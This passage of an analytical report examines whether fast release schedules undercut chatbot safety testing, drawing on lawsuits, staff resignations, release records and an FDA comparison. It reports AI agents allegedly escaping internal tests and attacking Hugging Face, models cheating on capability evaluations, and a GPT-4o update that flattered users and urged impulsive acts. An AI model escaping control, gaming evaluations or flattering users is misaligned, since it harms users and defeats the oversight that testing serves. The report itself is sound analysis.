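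OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, with its clause about rivals' safeguards, came out the same month. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Fortune (2025) that it meant none of OpenAI's safety promises were "carved in stone". The clause and the testers' accounts make it more likely that competition affected testing as well as written policy, but OpenAI didn't say it had used the clause to shorten o3's tests.

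### Releases without a completed review

Some accounts describe safety reviews that were skipped rather than shortened. In a letter to Altman, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, cited reports that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft first denied this, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. The admission makes this one of the better-supported incidents. The people who used the unapproved model were members of the public.

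The Florida Attorney General describes two similar incidents, relying heavily on a New Yorker article from April 2026. In December 2022, Altman allegedly assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, but the board asked for proof and learned that the panel hadn't approved some of them. In 2023, Altman allegedly told OpenAI's president that, according to the company's lawyers, a new model didn't need a safety review. When asked about this, OpenAI's general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

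Former directors and executives have supported part of this account under oath. The Florida complaint cites court testimony by Tasha McCauley, a former board member, that the board was not confident it was receiving honest information. It also cites a deposition by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, about memos in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Altman, who also testified, has called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person".

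Sworn testimony deserves more weight than anonymous remarks, but McCauley and Sutskever both took part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. Their testimony is also more about honesty than release speed. Still, a board that doesn't know which reviews have taken place can't stop a release that skipped one. A law could address this by requiring a named official to confirm in writing that the tests are complete.

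### The state lawsuits

The ten state lawsuits are less about the pace of releases than the news coverage of rushed testing might suggest.

| Plaintiff | Filed | Main subject | Allegations about pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June 2026 | Harm to users and misleading marketing | OpenAI cut the testing of GPT-4o to beat Google |
| Eight other states | October 2026 | Agreeable design and misleading safety claims | Not a focus of the news reports |
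| California | November 2026 | AI agents that escaped from internal tests | OpenAI puts growth and rapid development before safety |

All three rows describe allegations from the opening stage of a lawsuit, not findings by a court.

On 1 June 2026, Florida sued several OpenAI companies and Altman personally in state court in Highlands County. It accuses them of breaking its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance. The state lists ten examples of unfair practices, including the lack of age checks, features that encourage compulsive use, and the sale of a dangerous product without adequate safety testing. Florida could therefore win without proving anything about the GPT-4o schedule, and a victory wouldn't necessarily confirm what it alleges about Google.

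The complaint also includes Altman's argument for releasing products early. At a TED conference in 2025, he said that companies learn to build safe systems by gradually releasing them while the stakes are relatively low. The argument has some merit, because no test before release can reproduce what hundreds of millions of people will do with a chatbot. But it works only if the company watches closely for harm and acts quickly when it finds any. It is also much less convincing for conversations about suicide, where the user's life may be at stake.

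On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that the company made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about risks including delusions, dangerous medical advice and encouragement to self-harm. The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict work on AI that improves itself unless OpenAI can show that the AI shares human values.

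The October suits are mainly about how OpenAI designs and advertises ChatGPT, so these allegations would matter just as much if the company had tested it for a year. A company that deliberately makes a chatbot agreeable already knows that it is agreeable, and a rule that only lengthened testing would do little to change the design or the advertising.

The suits also have a political side. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), all the attorneys general suing except Arizona's are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who took action against Meta in 2023. Attorneys general in both parties can gain from suing an unpopular technology company, but party politics doesn't make the allegations false. OpenAI's legal troubles aren't confined to Republican states, as it also faces dozens of private lawsuits and one from the Canadian province of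 British Columbia.

In its defence, OpenAI said it protects young users better than many competitors do, pointing to protections such as its parental controls. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the company promised to keep improving these protections. OpenAI also said it wanted to work with the states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

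This last point has some merit, even though it is convenient for a company being sued. A court order against OpenAI alone might send some users to a less careful competitor, as in the two-firm example.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

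California blames a company culture that puts growth and "rapid model development" ahead of safety. However, the state acknowledges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases to the public and leaves them out of some internal experiments. We can therefore learn little from the attack about whether ChatGPT responds well to a teenager in distress, or how long OpenAI tested it for that.

The case is somewhat relevant, indirectly, to consumer products. If California proves that OpenAI broke its own security policies to keep experiments moving, regulators would have less reason to trust the company's unverified descriptions of its other tests. The case also shows that testing can itself be dangerous, so a rule requiring longer tests of a model with advanced hacking abilities would also need to require a secure place to run them.

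### Why safety staff resigned

People who leave a company over safety give up a job and can speak under their own names, so their statements are often more credible than anonymous complaints. Most of these statements, however, concern the company's general priorities rather than a particular test.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned within days of the GPT-4o launch. Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024) that he said safety had lost out to new products. Florida alleges that the rushed review of GPT-4o caused his departure and Sutskever's. Leike's own public explanation was broader. He thought OpenAI should spend far more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models.

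He also had a grievance about resources. In 2023, OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of its computing power, but the team got only about 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker article. A company can neglect safety research in this way without shortening any product's tests.

OpenAI's leaders replied to Leike that they didn't know when future models would be safe enough to release, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). The report about o3 appeared less than a year later.

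William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work meant to keep launches on schedule. He left three months before GPT-4o came out, so he must have been talking about earlier products, which suggests that the problem went beyond one launch.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) he suspected that many safety researchers had left because they thought OpenAI was close to building human-level AI and wasn't ready for it, though he couldn't speak for all of them. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that Miles Brundage, who advised the company on preparing for such AI, resigned that October and that OpenAI disbanded his team. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the head of the preparedness team later stepped down too.

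The number of departures is hard to interpret. OpenAI grew quickly in these years and its staff could easily find other work, so some would have left anyway. To know whether safety staff were unusually unhappy, we would need to compare their departure rate with that of other employees.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in autumn 2026 is more informative because few people were better placed to compare what the company published with what it did. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he spent three and a half years there and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). OpenAI confirmed to reporters that he had worked on its system cards and had left in late September, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职*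 (2026).

Robinson explained his decision in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and does not take enough care. He praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working. He thought the company had succeeded through trial and error, but that this was no longer good enough because AI had become so capable. He recommended that AI companies learn from nuclear power stations, where slow planning and several layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) reports that he called the culture at OpenAI "broken" in an interview with NPR.

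Robinson's account supports the claim that frequent launches leave too little time for safety. But in the passages Constantin quotes, Robinson doesn't name a test that OpenAI cut short or a rival that made it hurry. His main example is OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. That failure is the subject of California's lawsuit, but it is not a danger to people chatting with ChatGPT.

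OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, monitoring its models better, and making sure they didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. The company had some evidence for its case, because it had just shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its safety tests, a decision Constantin reports in the same article as Robinson's criticism. This shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a major launch, at least when the result is clear and the danger is serious, but not that they last long enough to find every serious fault.

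Some readers questioned Robinson's motives. According to 凤凰网, one proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. Disclosure would be useful, but owning shares doesn't make the criticism less credible, because if Robinson still held OpenAI shares, he had a financial reason to keep quiet.

Staff who stay may have stronger reasons to keep quiet. Just before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three employees, whom the Wall Street Journal had identified as safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, replied that the public couldn't judge the decision without knowing what kind of information was involved. If OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals may have been reasonable. They could still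 discourage other employees from telling anyone about a shortened test, especially if the rules on what they may disclose are unclear.

Tech Brew (2026) reported in February that an OpenAI employee left soon after opposing a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raising concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. The timing doesn't prove that she lost her job because of her objections. Whether to allow sexual conversations is a design question, so that dispute would have arisen however long the company spent on testing.

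### One company and a few original sources

The number of news articles about rushed testing at OpenAI makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Futurism, The Decoder, the Washington Examiner and Windows Central all retold the same Washington Post report about GPT-4o, which was based on accounts from a handful of people. Florida then cited Futurism in its complaint, and other articles may now cite the complaint.

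The Post, the Financial Times and Robinson described similar pressure in three years and around different models. Some sources may have spoken to more than one newspaper, but they are unlikely to have all invented the problem. OpenAI has also confirmed parts of it, such as the use of checkpoints. It is reasonable to conclude that OpenAI has sometimes shortened its tests to meet a launch date. There is less evidence that it did so because of a particular rival, and very little that the shorter tests missed a fault that later harmed a chatbot user.

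It is much harder to say whether other companies do the same. An Anthropic researcher told the New Yorker that he often wondered whether "maybe we should just stop", according to Tech Brew. The company had also just disclosed in a safety report that its latest model was more susceptible to some harmful misuse. Both suggest unease about how fast the technology is moving, but neither describes a shortened test. In a 2024 open letter that Florida cites, former employees warned more generally that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

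OpenAI may attract more complaints because it behaves worse, but it also makes the most widely used chatbot, so journalists and prosecutors pay it more attention. Its employees may also find it easier to speak out, since OpenAI has published its whistleblowing policy and most of its competitors haven't. A lack of complaints from staff at Google, Meta, xAI or Character.AI would therefore not show that their testers have enough time, and a small companion app may have no safety team to complain.

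Internal records would be far better evidence than any of these accounts, and courts can force companies to hand them over. In May 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read his private diary aloud to a jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. If the Florida case gets that far, the state could ask for documents on how OpenAI chose the GPT-4o launch date.

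## Release records and companies' own post-mortems

Companies announce when they release a chatbot, and some safety documents state how long outsiders had to test it before release. After a few releases that went wrong, the developer published a post-mortem, an account of what failed and why. Anyone can check these records without relying on anonymous staff or waiting for a lawsuit to reach trial, although companies decide how much to disclose.

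### Release dates and testing windows

OpenAI has the fullest record. Most of its dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and the latest comes from Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Most of the testing windows come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. miclchen collected them with help from an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, and checked only some of them, so individual figures may be wrong. A dash means these sources give no figure, but the model may still have been tested.

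| OpenAI model | Release | Time since the model above | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | Length not stated |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 14 months | About 10 weeks (estimate) |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 122 days | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 168 days | 7 days |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 48 days | 15 days or 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 days | 4 weeks |
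| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 126 days | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 days | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 5 to 8 weeks | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 10 to 13 weeks | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 days | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 days | – |

On average, OpenAI released one of the models in the table about every six months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and about every 11 weeks from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2. The real pace was faster, because the table leaves out GPT-5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol and many smaller models.

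The records for Google, Anthropic and xAI have too many gaps to calculate release intervals.

| Model | Release | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | February 2024 | "A number of weeks" |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | About 1 week |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1 week |
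| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 29 September 2025 | Less than 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 24 November 2025 | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5 February 2026 | 3 working days to 1 week |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September 2026 | – |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | – |

Only half of the 24 releases have a testing window, and neither of xAI's does. The figures also cover only outside testers, who mostly look for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. They don't measure how long a company's own staff tested conversations about suicide or emotional dependence, which matters more for a consumer standard.

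Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, described its access to GPT-5.6 Sol but did not give the dates of that access. OpenAI's release notes have no entry for the launch of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, although they list later changes to all three.

OpenAI's testing windows did not shrink along with its release intervals. Its shortest windows, six and seven days, followed intervals of 122 and 168 days, while o3 came 48 days after GPT-4.5 and its outside testers had at least 15 days. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, longer than any stated window since GPT-4o. Anthropic's windows were already about a week in early 2025. These figures don't show a steady decline in testing time, but they are too few to rule out an effect of release pace.

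A company can give one group much less time than another to test the same model. miclchen estimates that outside testers had GPT-4o for about 10 weeks before its launch, yet OpenAI's own team had to fit its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. The 15-day figure for o3 therefore doesn't refute the people who told the Financial Times that testers had only days.

### What testers can do in a week or two

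*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares these windows with the 20 business days that an EU code of practice describes as appropriate for most tests. Of the stated windows since GPT-4o, only METR's access to GPT-5 was that long. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious faults, because they lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But besides causing delay, a longer window gives the company more time to change the model, so testers may end up assessing a very different version from the one the public gets.

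Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its release. It decided not to give a formal assessment, because developing the experiments it needed would have taken significant time.

A two-week testing period can leave much less usable time. According to METR's log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released on 19 November 2025, METR received an early version on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the newer version was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later, on 14 November.

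Developers also decide whether outsiders get access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), independent testers have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch.

### The update that made ChatGPT sycophantic

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the chatbot validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

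The problem arose in post-training, where OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the new version, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

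Suppose, to show how this can happen with invented numbers, that a user asks about a bad business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering answer 5, while the thumbs signal gives the honest answer 4 and the flattering answer 9. If the thumbs signal has weight *w*, training favours flattery when 5 + 9*w* is greater than 8 + 4*w*, or when *w* is above 0.6. Three changes that each had the same effect as a weight of 0.25 would do no harm separately, but their combined weight of 0.75 would be enough to favour flattery.

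OpenAI had checked the combined version in several ways before launch.

| Check | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Safety tests, mostly for malicious use but also for topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
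| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | OpenAI had no such test in its launch process |

The update had scored well, but experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because users in the trial had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to let behaviour problems such as deception block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely or user trials went well. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version first.

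### More time or a different test

A longer trial of the same kind probably wouldn't have caught the problem, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and the new training signal had rewarded the model for giving answers people liked. More users would only have made that measurement more precise.

A sycophancy test would have been much more likely to catch the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was already researching emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of its launch process. This suggests that the gap in testing had more to do with the company's priorities than with its schedule.

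Extra time could still have helped if OpenAI had used it to investigate the experts' doubts. The company recognised the problem within two days of the update reaching all users, so a short trial that asked volunteers for detailed comments might have been enough to reveal it.

OpenAI wrote this account and had a reason to blame a gap in its tests rather than haste. According to its release notes, the intervals between GPT-4o updates fell from 78 days to 70, then 57, then 29 before the April update, which came nine days after the release of o3. This timing is consistent with haste, but it doesn't show that anyone cut a test short.

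Even under the new process, tests before release missed a fault again. In June 2025, five weeks after the post-mortem, OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini that it had deployed less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers. Automated monitoring had kept the fault from lasting long by detecting an increase in flagged content.

### Grok's failures

In July 2025, xAI's Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that an update late on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt.

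Elon Musk, who runs xAI, gave a somewhat different explanation. According to Maginative, he wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem by changing the system prompt, but that too much bad material was coming from the underlying model. If he was right, removing the old instructions would have fixed only part of the problem.

OpenAI had run many tests, but not the one that would have caught its problem. Asking xAI's chatbot a few dozen political questions would probably have exposed its fault within minutes. Requiring such a check before anyone changes a live chatbot's instructions would have done more good than an extra month of testing before each major release.

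xAI had already had a warning. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI executive, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and said that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. They could do so only because xAI let users read the instructions. This incident came days after the release of Grok 3, and the one in July came days before Grok 4. Hurry may have contributed, but xAI blamed a new employee in the first case and old code in the second.

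Early in 2026, people used Grok to create sexual images of real people, including children. This was one of the reasons xAI received an F for current harms in the AI Safety Index. A company doesn't need long tests to predict that people will ask an image generator for sexual pictures, so this failure probably had more to do with what xAI chose to allow than with how quickly it released the product.

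### Late and corrected safety documents

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers that April with some test results. When it added the model to ChatGPT on 14 May, OpenAI said GPT-4.1 had gone through its standard safety tests and directed readers to a new website for the detailed results.

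A company that publishes its safety test documentation late may still have run the tests on time, but outsiders can't check them until then, even though people are already using the product. Those people face the same risks if the company calls the release experimental.

Test results published at launch can be wrong. OpenAI released the GPT-6 Astra system card with the model on 3 September 2026. Nineteen days later, it corrected the card's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the test wrongly. If a law had set a pass mark on that test, OpenAI would have made the launch decision with the wrong numbers. OpenAI's public list of corrections is good practice, and regulators could require one from every company.

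Late changes to a model can also make test results outdated. Some early reviewers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in loops, stopped before finishing a task or gave confusing answers. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that OpenAI believed some of these reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. Safety tests that OpenAI runs on checkpoints can also become outdated if the model changes afterwards.

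### Releases that companies delayed or restricted

Companies have also slowed down for safety. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests, paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and slowed development until it had the right safeguards.

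OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. New monitoring had added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its warning, first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users. Even with the delay, Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol reached ChatGPT, a shorter interval than OpenAI's average since GPT-5. A company can therefore delay a release for safety and still release models quickly.

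OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety tests, and released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks afterwards. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September but restricted Mythos 5.1 to selected organisations instead of delaying it. Restricting access costs less than cancelling a product, because the company can still sell it to approved customers.

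These examples show that companies don't always put competition ahead of safety. But Astra's delay followed from a written rule on Critical capabilities in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had no comparable rule for sycophancy in April 2025, and it went ahead with the launch despite some of its experts' doubts.

### Whether pace explains the failures

Competition influences when companies launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 the month after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and Fortune (2025) described the launch as an attempt to silence concerns that OpenAI was falling behind. But a company might hurry by making staff work longer hours, leaving out features or testing less, and a release date doesn't show which it did.

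Shorter tests may be reasonable when a new version changes little. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk incremental improvement, so it could rely partly on earlier results for GPT-5. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that testers may need less access to a model for minor updates. However, OpenAI considered its April 2025 update too subtle to actively announce. A small technical change can greatly affect how a chatbot treats people, and a company may not know this until it runs the right test.

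Automation can also shorten testing without making it worse, but people still have to check unusual results. During the tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them. With GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating made the main result almost meaningless. METR estimated that the model could complete half of all software tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither number reliable, so running the same test for longer wouldn't have solved the problem.

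Differences between companies may matter more than differences in testing time. Outside testers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week and GPT-5 for four weeks, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored much better in the mental health tests by Weilnhammer and colleagues. Testing time may still matter, because the outside testers were looking mainly for other dangers. But the comparison shows that a regulator shouldn't use the length of outside testing to measure how safe a chatbot is for vulnerable users.

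To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how long each version was tested, how much it differed from the previous one, and how many serious faults people found after release. The April 2025 update is one of the few cases with a detailed account. There, the choice of tests and the decision to overrule the experts explain more of what happened than the release pace does.

### Frequent releases as a way to fix faults

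Companies can argue, with some evidence, that frequent releases make chatbots safer because users get improvements sooner. In October 2025, 57 days after launching GPT-5, OpenAI updated its faster version, GPT-5 Instant, to recognise distress better and direct people to crisis services. The company said this version handled such conversations as well as the slower GPT-5 Thinking. A rule that made OpenAI wait for GPT-5.2 would have delayed this improvement for people in distress.

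The benefit of faster releases depends on how often they cause new problems. If a company discovers faults at random times and fixes them only in its next major release, each fix waits half a release interval on average. At OpenAI's recent average of 78 days between releases, that wait is 39 days, compared with about 88 days at its earlier pace. Suppose the company finds one old fault a year, and each release has a 20% chance of introducing an equally serious new one. The faster schedule cuts exposure to the old fault by 49 days but adds about 2.6 releases a year. Those extra releases add about 16 days of exposure if new faults last 30 days, which leaves the faster schedule safer, but 52 days if new faults last 100 days, which makes the slower schedule slightly safer.

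The 20% and the number of old faults are invented, but the example shows why the argument for speed depends on finding new faults quickly. Companies don't always find them quickly. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at its "Extended" setting, and it didn't restore the old level until 4 February. OpenAI reported no harm from the mistake. But more reasoning made at least one model safer in SAFE-Teen, so an accidental change to this setting could affect safety.

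The argument for speed is also weaker because a company can fix a fault without releasing a new model. OpenAI was already sending sensitive parts of conversations to its reasoning models before the October update, and Anthropic fixed most of the problems in its June 2026 models by changing a system prompt. A regulator could require longer tests for major releases while allowing urgent safety fixes to go out immediately. Those fixes would still need a quick check, because changing a chatbot's instructions can do a lot of damage, as the July 2025 Grok failure showed.

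### What a gradual rollout can catch

In a staged rollout, a company gives a new version to a small group first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. This limits the number of people exposed to a fault and can reveal problems that no tester thought of.

A small trial can easily miss rare harm, however. If a chatbot responds dangerously in one conversation in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 independent conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no such response. If 1.2 billion people each have one conversation a week after release, they will receive about 12,000 dangerous responses every week. A trial of a million conversations would almost certainly include several, but the company would still have to recognise them, and user ratings may not help because a user whose delusion the chatbot has encouraged may well press thumbs-up.

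Harm that develops slowly is even harder to catch, because a two-week trial can't show whether people become dependent on a chatbot over six months. Companies also tend to start with users who are unlikely to reveal this harm. Astra went first to selected organisations, so its first users were unlikely to include many lonely 14-year-olds. Deliberately starting with vulnerable people would be worse, so companies have to test with simulated conversations before any trial with the public.

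A staged rollout also works only if the company can withdraw the product. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day because it runs ChatGPT on its own computers. But in August 2025, it released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that anyone can download and run. If such a model has a serious fault, the developer can publish a better version but can't take back the copies people already have.

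## Other industries: deadlines, faster releases and safety rules

Chatbot release records are too short and patchy to show how time pressure affects safety. The records are much better for drug regulation, where researchers can compare hundreds of decisions, and for ordinary software, where they can compare one product before and after its maker sped up releases. Cars in the United States have had federal safety standards since 1968, and economists have debated whether those standards work.

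### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug, and until 1992 it had no deadline for deciding. Congress then let it collect fees from drug companies, and in return it had to review nine in ten drugs within a set time. The limit was six months for "priority" drugs, which improve on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest, cut to 10 in 1997. If the FDA missed this target, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars.

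Approvals soon bunched up before the deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the new system, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline, the rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Approval rates showed no such peak before 1992.

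In *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested whether hurried drugs were less safe by comparing those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a serious problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the FDA's most severe label warning. The FDA pointed out mistakes in their data, and KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both the original and corrected figures. Originally, 14% of the near-deadline drugs had a serious problem, compared with 3% of the others. After the corrections, it was 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others.

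The corrections therefore reduced the ratio to three, from nearly five. The new percentages amount to roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few misclassified warnings can noticeably change the result. A gap of this size would still be unlikely to arise by chance. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings, but said that the FDA's records had missed many too, and put his raw data online.

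Later studies have had conflicting results on whether the link is real. Carpenter and new co-authors found it again in 2012, and Downing and colleagues also found it in 2017. The Downing results appear in the library post *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. But Schick, Miller and colleagues found no link in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017). Their co-author Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had challenged the 2008 study.

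| Study | Drugs examined | Result for drugs approved near a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, corrected | 314 | 15% had a serious problem, compared with 5% of other drugs |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 | 1.9 times the rate of safety events |
| Schick and colleagues | 219 | No link between the review time window and later warnings or withdrawals |

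The studies cover many of the same drugs, so the three positive results aren't independent confirmations. The negative result is based on only 11 withdrawals and 30 warnings, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Downing and colleagues had more events because they also counted the FDA's public safety notices. A deadline effect seems more likely than not, but its size is uncertain.

Downing and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest, so a short review was evidently not dangerous in itself. The FDA probably finishes straightforward cases early, which means drugs still under review near the deadline are more likely to have unanswered questions. Similarly, a week of testing may be plenty for a chatbot version that raises no concerns but far too little for one that worries testers.

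Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the damage happens at the end of a review, when officials should be discussing the remaining risks and deciding which warnings to put on the label. They explain that an agency might accept this because a missed deadline is obvious at once, while the harm from a bad decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. A chatbot company deciding whether to postpone a launch faces much the same choice.

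### Rushing without an official deadline

A chatbot company sets its own launch date and pays no fine for moving it, so informal deadlines are a closer comparison than formal ones. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug regulators rush approvals even when no rule requires it. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of approvals came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

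Official targets can't easily explain this pattern, because they differ between countries and are counted from the date of each application. The FDA reports its yearly output in September, not December. Cohen and colleagues think officials want to finish pending work before a break.

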